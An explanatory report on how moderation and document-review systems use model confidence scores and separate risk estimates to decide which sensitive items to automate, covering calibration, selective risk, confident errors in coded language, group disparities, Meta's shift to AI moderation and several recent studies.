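# Model confidence and separate risk estimates in deciding which sensitive content to automate

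## How a system decides which content to automate

Content classification means sorting posts, images, messages or documents into categories defined by a policy or law. Social media companies use it to find material that breaks their rules. Law firms use it in lawsuits to separate the emails a client must give the other side from those it may withhold. People cannot read everything, so most organisations let software decide some items alone and send the rest to reviewers. The software usually makes that split using its own confidence score. An organisation can add a second signal, most notably a risk estimate from a separately trained model, but it is unclear when this catches mistakes that the confidence score misses.

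Sensitive content includes hate speech, self-harm, sexual material, and documents that are private or legally privileged. Errors in either direction cause harm. For example, a woman might post a racist message she received, slur included, to expose the sender. Removing her post silences the target of the abuse, but leaving real abuse up fails to protect other targets. In document review, an in-house lawyer's email about a contract may be legal advice, which privilege protects, or business advice, which it generally does not. Disclosing legal advice reveals the client's legal thinking to the opponent, while withholding business advice breaches the duty to disclose.

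A classifier is a program that gives each possible class a probability. For the woman's post, it might give 0.92 to hate speech, 0.05 to harassment and 0.03 to no violation. The system picks the most likely class, and the probability of that class, 0.92, is its confidence. The operator has set a confidence threshold of 0.90. Above the threshold, the system acts alone, allowing the post if the chosen class is no violation and removing it otherwise. Below the threshold, a person reviews the post. In document review, the corresponding outcomes are handing over the document, withholding it and asking a lawyer. This item-by-item decision is called routing. Because 0.92 exceeds 0.90, the system wrongly removes the woman's post, and no reviewer sees the error.

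### Where the confidence score comes from

A conventional classifier, typically a neural network that engineers have trained on labelled examples, computes one raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw numbers of 3, 0 and −1 become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the confidence is 0.936. The confidence is high whenever one raw number is well above the others, whether or not the answer is correct.

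A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To use one as a classifier, an operator puts the policy and the item into the prompt and asks for a label. The operator then uses the probability of the label's first token as the model's confidence.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, documented a live system of this kind at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. SIRF is a language model that judges whole accounts against about a hundred policies, using the profile, recent posts, comments, devices and user reports. The deployed model emits a label of four or five tokens and no explanation. Its score is

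$$c = p(y_1 \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ the first token of the label. The model always emits the likeliest token, so $c$ is also the highest probability at that position. Some of the finer labels begin with the same token. For those the engineers record the first eight token probabilities and read the score at the first position that tells the predicted label from its rivals.

SIRF reviews accounts that an older decision-tree model has flagged as suspicious and classifies each as risky, benign or borderline. A risky verdict with a very high score escalates the case automatically, and a confident benign verdict releases the account. All other cases stay in the older model's process rather than going to a person. Automatic escalation covers about 10% of flagged accounts, and the number of good accounts released equals 20% of the older model's original false alarms. Borderline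 verdicts never trigger an automatic decision. No model that Wu and colleagues tested could identify more than 19.2% of the borderline accounts while being right 95% of the time.

The remaining way to get a score is to ask the model how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and have software read the number out of the reply. Wu and colleagues decided against this, citing earlier experiments in which stated confidence was generally too high. They also avoided using the token probability of a label that follows a written chain of reasoning, because the reasoning affects that probability.

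Asking a model how confident it is has the advantage of working with any model that can answer. Wu and colleagues had to leave Claude, Doubao and GLM out of their comparison because their interfaces don't return token probabilities. GPT-5.4 returned coarse probabilities, with only 17.5% of its first-token values distinct, compared with 66 to 76% for the other models. A threshold cannot separate items that have the same score.

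### Measuring confidence on ten items

Suppose a classifier has labelled ten posts and people have checked all ten. Seven labels are right and three are wrong. The table lists the posts from highest to lowest confidence.

| Post | Confidence | Label | Coverage if the system automates down to this row | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0/2 = 0.00 |
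| 3 | 0.97 | wrong | 30% | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.94 | right | 40% | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.92 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | 90% | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 0.30 |

Coverage is the share of items the system decides without review. With a threshold of 0.90, it decides five of the ten, so coverage is 50%. Selective risk is the error rate among the items it decides. One of the five is wrong, so selective risk is 20%. In this table, raising the threshold from post 7 to post 3 increases the error rate because one of the mistakes is near the top, although operators usually expect a stricter threshold to reduce errors.

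Calibration is the agreement between confidence and observed accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels with a confidence of 0.80 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence and accuracy differ. The analyst sorts items into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. In an example with ten posts, five have a confidence above 0.90 and five below. The upper five have an average confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.16. The lower five have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, a gap of 0.10. The two bins are the same size, so the ECE is the simple average of the gaps, 0.13.

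Error ranking is a separate property that describes how well the score places wrong labels below right ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven right and three wrong labels make 21 pairs. The wrong label on post 3 ranks below two right labels, the one on post 8 below six, and the one on post 10 below all seven, so the order is correct in 15 pairs and AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

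The risk–coverage curve plots the table's last column against coverage, showing the error rate an operator would accept at each possible threshold. The area under the curve, AURC, summarizes it in one number, where lower is better. With ten items, the area can be taken as the average of the last column, which is 0.19. It would have been 0.06 if the three mistakes had ranked last, and 0.30 on average, the same as the classifier's overall error rate, if the order had been random. AURC therefore depends on both how often a classifier errs and how well its confidence separates errors from correct answers, so a more accurate classifier can have a better AURC even if its ranking is worse.

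Calibration can easily change without affecting how posts are ranked. Subtracting 0.13 from every confidence in the table lowers the ECE from 0.13 to 0.03, using the same two groups of five. Post 3 is still third, AUROC and AURC don't change, and a threshold lowered by the same 0.13 automates exactly the same posts.

Wu and colleagues compared SIRF with a model that had the same starting point and final training but no extra training on the platform's policies. SIRF had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), 0.176 against 0.128. But at the threshold that mattered to the platform, where at least 95% of a model's risky verdicts were correct, SIRF found 71.3% of the risky accounts in a test set of 1,000, while the comparison model found 56.2%. A standard recalibration then cut SIRF's ECE to 0.029 without changing the share of risky accounts it found at that level of precision.

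The size of SIRF's lead is less certain than the lesson about calibration. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same 1,000 accounts on which they reported results. On a second set of 4,638 accounts, balanced across categories, the lead shrank to 1.4 percentage points (79.5% against 78.1%). The correct answers for the 1,000 accounts also came from the platform's own past decisions plus a random human re-check, so repeating the platform's consistent errors could be scored as correct.

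### Three meanings of "risk"

Selective risk is an error rate. "Risk" has other meanings in this field, and a "risk score" can measure different things depending on who trained the model that produces it.

"Risk" can mean the probability that a particular decision is wrong, the harm that would follow if it is, or the sensitivity of the subject matter, whatever the system decides about it. Meta (2026) uses the second meaning when it reserves its "highest risk" decisions for people, giving as examples appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. SIRF's "risky" label is closest to the third meaning, because it marks accounts that break the rules, and the model may be right about nearly all of them.

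Subject sensitivity, probability of error and expected decision cost (probability of error times the cost of an error) can rank the same content differently, as three invented examples show. An explicit suicide threat is highly sensitive, but a classifier may misjudge such posts only 1% of the time. If a mistake has a cost of 100 units, the expected cost is 1. A joke in slang between friends has a 30% chance of error and a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 0.3. A dull email about a meeting date includes one sentence of legal advice. The classifier has a 5% chance of error and disclosure has a cost of 200, so the expected cost is 10. Ranking by subject sensitivity would send the suicide threat to a reviewer first, and ranking by probability of error would send the joke first, but the email is the best use of the reviewer's time. Calibration matters here too, because the calculation needs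 a real probability and not just a rank.

### Meta's move from reviewers to language models

Meta is running the largest current test of automated decisions on sensitive content. In May 2025 its quarterly integrity report said that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025), a US public radio station. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named Accenture among the firms that had supplied the moderators. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) said the company would move to "AI-first enforcement" only once the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems in all tests, including comparison with its most experienced reviewers.

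The Financial Times' *Meta looks to AI to review harmful content in cost-cutting drive* appeared on 25 June 2026. According to the summary in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, language models had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta and were to handle nine out of ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Summaries of the report differ on when the models replaced the first half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, while World Journal's *Meta加速AI取代人工審查 年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出* puts it in 2026. Insiders expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the motive and pointed to quality. It said that in tests since March, the models had made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and caught 10% more actual violations.

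Those figures, if they hold, are a serious argument for automation, since human reviewers make mistakes too. But the 13% reduction is relative. If reviewers got 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the models would get 87 wrong, and the average doesn't show where those 87 fall. In March, Meta claimed to have reduced mistakes by more than 60% for adult sexual solicitation. If the tests are comparable, the reduction in other policy areas must be below 13%, and in some the models could make more mistakes than human reviewers. As Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out, the figures come from internal tests with no independent check, and the published accounts do not explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered.

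Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content that users produced in a quarter of 2025. This is a share of all content, whereas a selective risk for removals would divide by the number of removals. Users produced hundreds of billions of pieces that quarter, nearly all of them harmless, and each hundred billion could include nearly 100 million wrongful removals. The figure also leaves out violations that stayed up.

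Some employees object to the pace. The Financial Times' sources said that the models blocked or hid harmless content and that Meta had too few measures of their performance, which Meta disputes. In November, workers told The Guardian anonymously that moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size. They said that the systems misread context, especially in languages other than English, and that each error reaches more users because the systems work fast. One of them said that Meta was also cutting the full-time staff who had handled the harder cases, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, called the new models promising in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

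The employees gave no error rates, so their account does not refute Meta's averages. The models may make fewer mistakes overall while people correct fewer of the remaining ones. There is little outside evidence on corrections. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, documented 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, though a documented incident is not necessarily an error or an AI decision. Infobae reports that 296 cases across all the platforms the group tracked had a recorded appeal. Only 98 of those had a documented reply, and it is unknown whether people wrote the replies.

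## Why a confidence threshold never reviews some errors

A system can be right in almost all of its automatic decisions and still let through a large share of a platform's harmful posts. A hypothetical platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 20,000 are harmful. The system allows 900,000 posts automatically, removes 10,000 automatically and sends 90,000 to reviewers. Of the posts it allows, 2,700 are harmful, a selective risk of 0.3%. But no reviewer sees those 2,700 posts, which make up 13.5% of all the harmful posts.

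Most of the errors that never reach review come from one small part of the platform, where some users have given ordinary words a hateful meaning. The classifier's training data predates those meanings, so it is as confident about these users' posts as about anyone else's.

| Posts | Number | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed automatically, coded language | 20,000 | 1,800 | 9% |
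| Allowed automatically, all other language | 880,000 | 900 | 0.1% |
| Removed automatically or reviewed | 100,000 | 17,300 | 17.3% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% |

An allowed post in coded language is almost 90 times as likely to be harmful as an allowed post without it. The average harm rate among allowed posts stays low because coded posts make up only 2.2% of what the system allows.

### Why calibration does not reveal the problem

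Suppose the classifier gives every allowed post a confidence of 0.997. That implies 2,700 errors in 900,000 posts, which is the actual number, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated on these posts overall. But the same confidence implies only 60 errors among the coded posts, which have 1,800, and 2,640 among the others, which have 900. The coded posts have 1,740 more errors than implied and the others have 1,740 fewer, so the differences cancel. Because calibration is averaged over all these posts, it would be the same if the errors were spread evenly.

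The usual recalibration methods don't help either, because they compute the new score from the old one alone, so posts that shared a score still share one. If the recalibration is monotone, posts with different scores also stay in the same order, as they did after subtracting 0.13 in the ten-post example. An operator who knew which posts were coded could recalibrate them separately. The model's confidence on those posts would then drop to 0.91, and a threshold of 0.99 would send all 20,000 to reviewers.

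Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, reported a similar pattern in a classifier for comments on news sites. The classifier's expected calibration error was 0.013 on 20,000 test comments, but between 0.039 and 0.144 on comments that mentioned one of eight identity groups. Surana tried temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a single constant, but the best constant was 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. The gap between groups is probably smaller than it looks, because chance alone creates differences between confidence and accuracy when bins hold few comments. The highest figure, 0.144, comes from 83 comments sorted into 15 bins.

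### What a higher threshold catches

An operator who worries about these errors can raise the threshold. Suppose that the scores of the allowed posts now differ slightly, and that confidence ranks errors well in ordinary language but no better than chance in coded language. If the operator raises the threshold enough to send the 90,000 allowed posts with the lowest confidence to review, those posts might include 600 of the 900 harmful posts in ordinary language but only 180 of the 1,800 in coded language.

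Reviewers now have twice as much work and catch 780 more harmful posts, one for every 115 extra posts they read. Selective risk among allowed posts falls from 0.30% to 0.24%, but for posts in coded language it is still 9% (1,620 of the remaining 18,000). An operator who looks only at the average would think the change had worked, although it reduced risk only for posts in ordinary language.

Sending all 20,000 coded posts to reviewers instead would catch 1,800 harmful posts with less than a quarter of the extra work. But the confidence score doesn't distinguish those posts from others, and a threshold high enough to guarantee catching them all would send every allowed post to review.

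### When labels come only from reviewers

If the operator retrains the classifier each month on the posts that reviewers have labelled, the training set will contain none of the coded posts that the system allowed, so the new classifier will probably allow similar posts too. If engineers also add the automatic decisions as though they were correct, the training set will include 1,800 hateful posts labelled "harmless".

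Monitoring can miss the same errors. If the harmful share of allowed coded posts rose from 9% to 30%, the system would let through 6,900 harmful posts instead of 2,700, but every statistic the operator computes from reviewers' decisions could stay the same.

Some labels also come from users, who can appeal against removals and report posts that stay up, although people who share a code are unlikely to report each other. In *Beat the Machine* (a 2011 workshop paper, with a journal version in 2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost wrote that when a classifier passes a page of hate speech as harmless, its operator usually never finds out. They contrasted this with credit card fraud, where the customer eventually notices the charge and tells the bank.

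Common ways of choosing extra items to label also miss errors the model makes with high confidence. Many active learning methods, which select the most useful examples for training, pick the items the model is least sure about. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the same practice with cat photos, which a person checks only if the model is uncertain. It also notes that confidence correlates with performance, which is why the practice is reasonable for most errors.

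Auditing a random sample does catch confident errors, but slowly when harm is rare. Attenberg and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that is 95% accurate on both hateful and harmless pages, with fewer than one page in 1,000 being hateful. Someone checking pages at random would read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier had missed, and would also find about 1,000 false alarms.

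### Paying people to find confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues called a model's low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and its high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) later formally defined an unknown unknown as a wrong prediction whose confidence $c$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$, which is essentially a confident error.

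Attenberg and colleagues made a paid game of finding such errors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They tested two classifiers meant to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Workers submitted addresses of pages they thought a classifier would get wrong, and trusted judges decided whether the workers were right. Workers earned one cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for each error.

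At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers let them see the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. The researchers then made the two kinds of error separate tasks and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so that workers earned the most for finding its most confident mistakes.

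For comparison, student interns checked pages drawn in equal numbers from each band of confidence scores. They found errors in 9% of the pages for the hate speech classifier and 16% for the adult content classifier. In the game, 27% of submissions for hate speech and just over 25% for adult content were errors. These rates favour the game because its players could see the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page. The classifier's confidence in its errors is a more informative comparison. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had labelled the page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the errors in the interns' sample were borderline cases.

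The players' finds also resembled each other. A new model trained on some of them classified the rest fairly well but did poorly on the errors from the interns' sample. Attenberg and colleagues concluded that the original classifiers had whole areas of systematic error, not just a few odd pages. Another possible reason for the resemblance is that players searched for pages in similar ways.

Once people have found such errors, retraining on them only partly helps. Lippmann and colleagues had people and a larger language model describe why a classifier had failed and write new training examples to match. This cut confident errors on sentiment and two other language tasks by 19% on average, without lowering accuracy much. The classifiers were BERT and Llama 2, which are both old now.

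### When a higher threshold makes a group's results worse

In the invented example, raising the threshold left the error rate on coded language unchanged. Raising a threshold can also increase a group's error rate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a proof and experiments.

They combined confidence and correctness into one number, the margin. For a classifier with two classes, confidence is

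$$\hat{c} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability of the chosen class. It is 0 when $\hat{p}$ is 0.5 and 1 when $\hat{p}$ is about 0.88. The margin is $\hat{c}$ if the answer is right and $-\hat{c}$ if it is wrong, so a confident error has a large negative margin. With a threshold $\tau$, the system automates right answers with margins of at least $\tau$ and wrong answers with margins of at most $-\tau$, and sends everything in between to review. If $F(m)$ is the share of items with a margin below $m$, accuracy among the automated items is

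$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}.$$

In two invented groups, margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The first group has an average margin of 1, and 84% of its answers are right before any review. Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 1 increases accuracy on the unreviewed answers to 96%, because the band around zero contains a larger share of the group's wrong answers than of its right ones. The second group has an average margin of −0.5, and 31% of its answers are right before review. The same threshold cuts accuracy to 18%, because the band contains a larger share of this group's right answers.

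Jones and colleagues proved that raising the threshold increases accuracy if at least half the answers were right to begin with, and reduces it otherwise. Their proof covers any symmetric margin distribution in which the logarithm of $F$ is concave up to the mean, as it is for bell curves. A monotone recalibration wouldn't change the result.

In the experiments, a group was a combination of the correct label and a misleading feature. In the comment data, for example, harmless comments mention Christianity more often than toxic ones do, so a classifier can learn to treat a mention as a sign that a comment is harmless. It then misses toxic comments that mention Christianity, which made up only 2,446 of the 269,038 training examples. The table gives the group with the lowest accuracy in each of the five datasets.

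| Dataset | Task | Group with the lowest accuracy | Its accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Waterbirds on land backgrounds | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Patients with fluid but no support device | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Mixed, with little gain |
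| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Neutral pairs with words such as "never" | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, so an operator who checked only the average would have seen no problem. On MultiNLI, where every group gained, automating half the items instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong automatic decisions but spread them over the groups at random. The real systems did worse for the worst group than the hypothetical ones. Results were similar when the researchers measured confidence by running the network several times with random parts switched off.

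These experiments show that the problem can occur, but not how often. Jones and colleagues picked datasets on which earlier studies had already found models relying on misleading features, and the text classifiers were versions of BERT. Some apparent confident errors may also be labeling mistakes. In a follow-up experiment, accuracy fell at very high thresholds in two MultiNLI groups. The researchers checked the 20 highest-confidence examples in those groups and found that 17 were mislabeled.

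### Attempts to protect every group

That follow-up tested a remedy called group DRO, which trains a model to do as well as possible on whichever group has the highest loss. For models trained this way, raising the threshold generally improved accuracy in every group. But the method requires group labels during training, and an operator can't supply those for a code that nobody has noticed.

Surana got the opposite result on comments from the same source. With ordinary training, automating 70% of comments rather than all of them cut the error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. With group DRO, the error rate rose as the system deferred more comments. Surana attributes this to poor calibration, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a poorly calibrated model can still rank its predictions well by confidence. Group DRO also created confident errors. The share of harmless comments mentioning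 white people that received a toxicity score above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 9.3%. With ordinary training and 70% of comments automated, the error rate was still 11 percentage points higher on comments mentioning white people than on comments mentioning no group. The paper is a single-author preprint, and only 276 test comments mentioned white people, so neither study settles whether group DRO is safe to combine with a threshold.

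In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved that if a score is calibrated separately within each group, raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy or its precision (the share of comments flagged as toxic that are toxic). The proof doesn't cover the share of a group's toxic comments that the classifier catches, which Jones and colleagues measured when they scored toxic comments mentioning Christianity separately.

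Some newer methods deliberately send confident answers for review. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, look for subgroups that a classifier seems to treat unfairly and compare each decision about them with decisions about similar people. A decision that looks unfair can go to a person even if the classifier is confident. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets a maximum error rate that applies to every group, so a group with many errors gets fewer automatic answers. The researchers tested this method on exam questions and warn that such a group may receive less service. On a moderation platform, the group's posts would take up more of the review budget.

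## How well confidence finds errors on sensitive content

A model's less confident answers usually contain more of its mistakes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six open language models flag or pass about 1,400 items from seven existing safety datasets. The items included dangerous exchanges with chatbots, harmless requests that sound dangerous, descriptions of moral and immoral acts, attempts to trick a chatbot, offensive dialogue and hateful statements without slurs. About half were harmful. Hu ranked each model's answers by token probability and measured the error rate among the most confident ones.

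If a system sent a random half of the items to reviewers, the other half would on average have the same error rate as the full set. The full-coverage column therefore also shows the expected error rate under random referral.

| Model | Selective risk at full coverage | At 80% coverage | At 50% coverage | Share of all errors that stay in the confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 16% |
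| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the others and would be 50% if answers were referred to reviewers at random. Reviewers who read the less confident half of Qwen2.5-32B's answers would see 84% of its mistakes. Ranking the items within each dataset gives nearly the same result (4.9% instead of 4.4%), so the gain doesn't come from setting aside whole datasets that the model finds hard. For OLMo and Llama, reviewers who read the less confident half would miss more than a third of the mistakes.

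Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model's confidence ranks its errors. Mistral makes about 50% more mistakes than Gemma, but the same share of each model's mistakes falls in the lower-confidence half of its answers. GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model that Hu ran for reference, was almost as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B (84.7% against 86.4%), but its AURC (lower is better) was 0.093, about twice Qwen's 0.048.

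*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a similar gain for ResponseGuard, a small classifier that checks an AI assistant's answers along with any image in the conversation. When the less confident half of cases was sent for further review, the error rate on the remaining cases was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% across all cases. The remaining cases still contained 16% of all the errors. The error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% on text and from 20.1% to 8.4% on images. ResponseGuard was also less confident on images, where it made more mistakes. Na both built and tested the classifier, so an independent test would carry more weight.

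The same approach can save computing time when a stronger model, rather than a person, takes the uncertain items. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) puts a fast video classifier in front of a slower model that writes out its reasoning. The fast classifier decides alone when its confidence is at least 0.9. On AI-generated videos, the combination reached an average accuracy of 76.7%, the same as using the slow model for everything, and took 1.76 seconds per video instead of 5.02. The fast classifier alone reached 73.1%. Using confidence this way sent the slow model the videos it could help with, though almost a quarter of the final answers were still wrong.

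### Token probability, stated confidence and repeated sampling

Hu compared three measures of confidence on the same items: token probability, stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and agreement among five answers sampled from the same model.

Token probability ranked errors best for all six models. For Qwen2.5-32B, AURC was 0.048 with token probability, 0.067 with stated confidence and 0.115 with repeated sampling. Repeated sampling did worst for every model except OLMo, where it nearly tied with stated confidence. One likely reason is that five runs of a yes-or-no question produce only a few different scores, which leaves many items with the same score.

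Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for every model. Qwen2.5-7B had an expected calibration error of 0.086 with stated confidence and 0.195 with token probability. However, stated confidence ranks errors worse, so an operator who wanted to find errors would have chosen the wrong measure by looking only at calibration.

### The same threshold on different models

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests two models, Jev and Laya, that read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice and a confidence score instead of text. The table shows what would happen if a platform automated every answer with confidence of at least 0.8.

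| Task | Model | Accuracy on all items | Coverage | Accuracy on automated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a Bluesky post safe or unsafe? | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
| Which community rule, if any, does a Reddit comment break? | Jev | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| | Laya | 37.1% | 4.4% | 56.0% |
| Which of Facebook's 41 hate speech policies, if any, does a sentence break? | Jev | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
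| | Laya | 22.0% | 5.2% | 27.9% |

If Jev decided only the Bluesky posts it was confident about, it would handle almost three quarters of them, and its error rate would fall from 13.3% to 5.7%. But about 31% of its mistakes would remain, because it was confident when it made them. Laya's confident answers on the same posts were slightly less accurate than its answers overall. About 70% of the posts were safe, so a program that called every post safe would have been more accurate than Laya at either setting.

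A confidence threshold of 0.8 also gives different error rates on different tasks. Jev's automated answers were wrong 6% of the time on Bluesky and 32% of the time on Reddit. The Reddit task is harder because an answer counts as correct only if it names the exact rule, but an operator who reused the Bluesky threshold on Reddit would still get more than five times the error rate.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) found equally large differences between models on a related task. Four language models read 300 requests on subjects such as weapons, self-harm and fraud, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse the request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then responded to the request in a new conversation, and Gondil compared the response with the prediction.

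GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence level to 87% of all its predictions and about 80% of its wrong ones. Its error rate was 10.2% at that level and about 17% at the levels below, so its confidence was somewhat informative. But it was of little practical use, because automating just the predictions at the highest level would have lowered the error rate only from 11.1% to 10.2%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave most of its predictions (85%) the top score, but its error rate on those was 1.7%, compared with 4.3% overall. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate when it was most confident. It was right 76.3% of the time at the top score and 80.0% overall, which implies about 94% at lower scores. Gondil attributes this to poor calibration and recommends confidence-based routing only for well-calibrated models. But recalibration that keeps the order of the scores couldn't fix this, because Llama's most confident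 predictions were its least accurate. These results are only indirect evidence about moderation, since the models were predicting their own refusals rather than classifying other people's posts.

### Confidence on dangerous medical answers

The moderation studies above count every mistake equally. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates dangerous mistakes from the rest. The study tested 34 language models on 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about radiology. Before the models ran, a radiologist marked an option "high-risk" if it could lead to meaningful harm if a doctor acted on it and, by a stricter standard, "unsafe" if it directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.

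The researchers measured confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly. Confidence is 100% if the model always picks the same option and falls as its answers spread out. The model saw either the question alone or the question with one of three additions: a report from an automated search of a radiology reference site, as much retrieved text as would fit, or a short explanation that the radiologist had written knowing the correct answer.

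| Information given | Accuracy | Confidence on correct answers | Confidence on high-risk errors | High-risk errors, share of all answers | Dangerous errors with confidence of at least 80%, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 94.9% | 87.8% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Automated search report | 78.1% | 96.8% | 93.0% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much text as fits | 74.0% | 91.6% | 81.4% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
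| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 98.5% | 85.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

With the question alone, confidence was only 7 points lower on high-risk errors than on correct answers, and about two thirds of the high-risk errors had a confidence of at least 80%. The radiologist's explanation made dangerous errors much rarer, but the remaining high-risk and unsafe answers still had an average confidence above 80%. In the condition with the most text, unsafe answers had an average confidence of 79.7%.

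Wind and colleagues conclude that the gap in average confidence is too narrow for a filter based on confidence, and suggest that a filter would need a gap of at least 30 points. But a filter's accuracy depends on how far the two sets of scores overlap, which the gap between averages doesn't show. If every correct answer had a confidence of 95% and every dangerous one 88%, a threshold of 90% would separate them perfectly. The table does show that most high-risk errors would pass a threshold of 80%.

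Two other features limit what a moderation team can conclude from the study. It measures confidence by repeated sampling, the method that did worst on moderation in Hu's comparison, and token probabilities might have found more of the errors. The danger labels are also uncertain. When a second, less experienced radiologist labelled the options independently, the two agreed on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels.

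### Why models are confident when they are wrong

Part of the explanation is the way classifiers learn. Training usually minimises a loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. With two classes, and a gap $z$ between the raw number for the correct class and the raw number for the other,

$$\text{loss} = \log(1+e^{-z}).$$

The loss falls from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.0001 at a gap of 9. It never reaches zero, so a model that already classifies its training examples correctly can keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps. The model then tends to produce wide gaps on new items too, including those it gets wrong.

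All six models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident in this way. The best constants for temperature scaling ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Dividing by 9 shrinks a gap of 9 to 1 and lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.73. The correction reduced calibration error to between a sixth and about a third of its original size. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because Hu tested finished models and did not vary their training.

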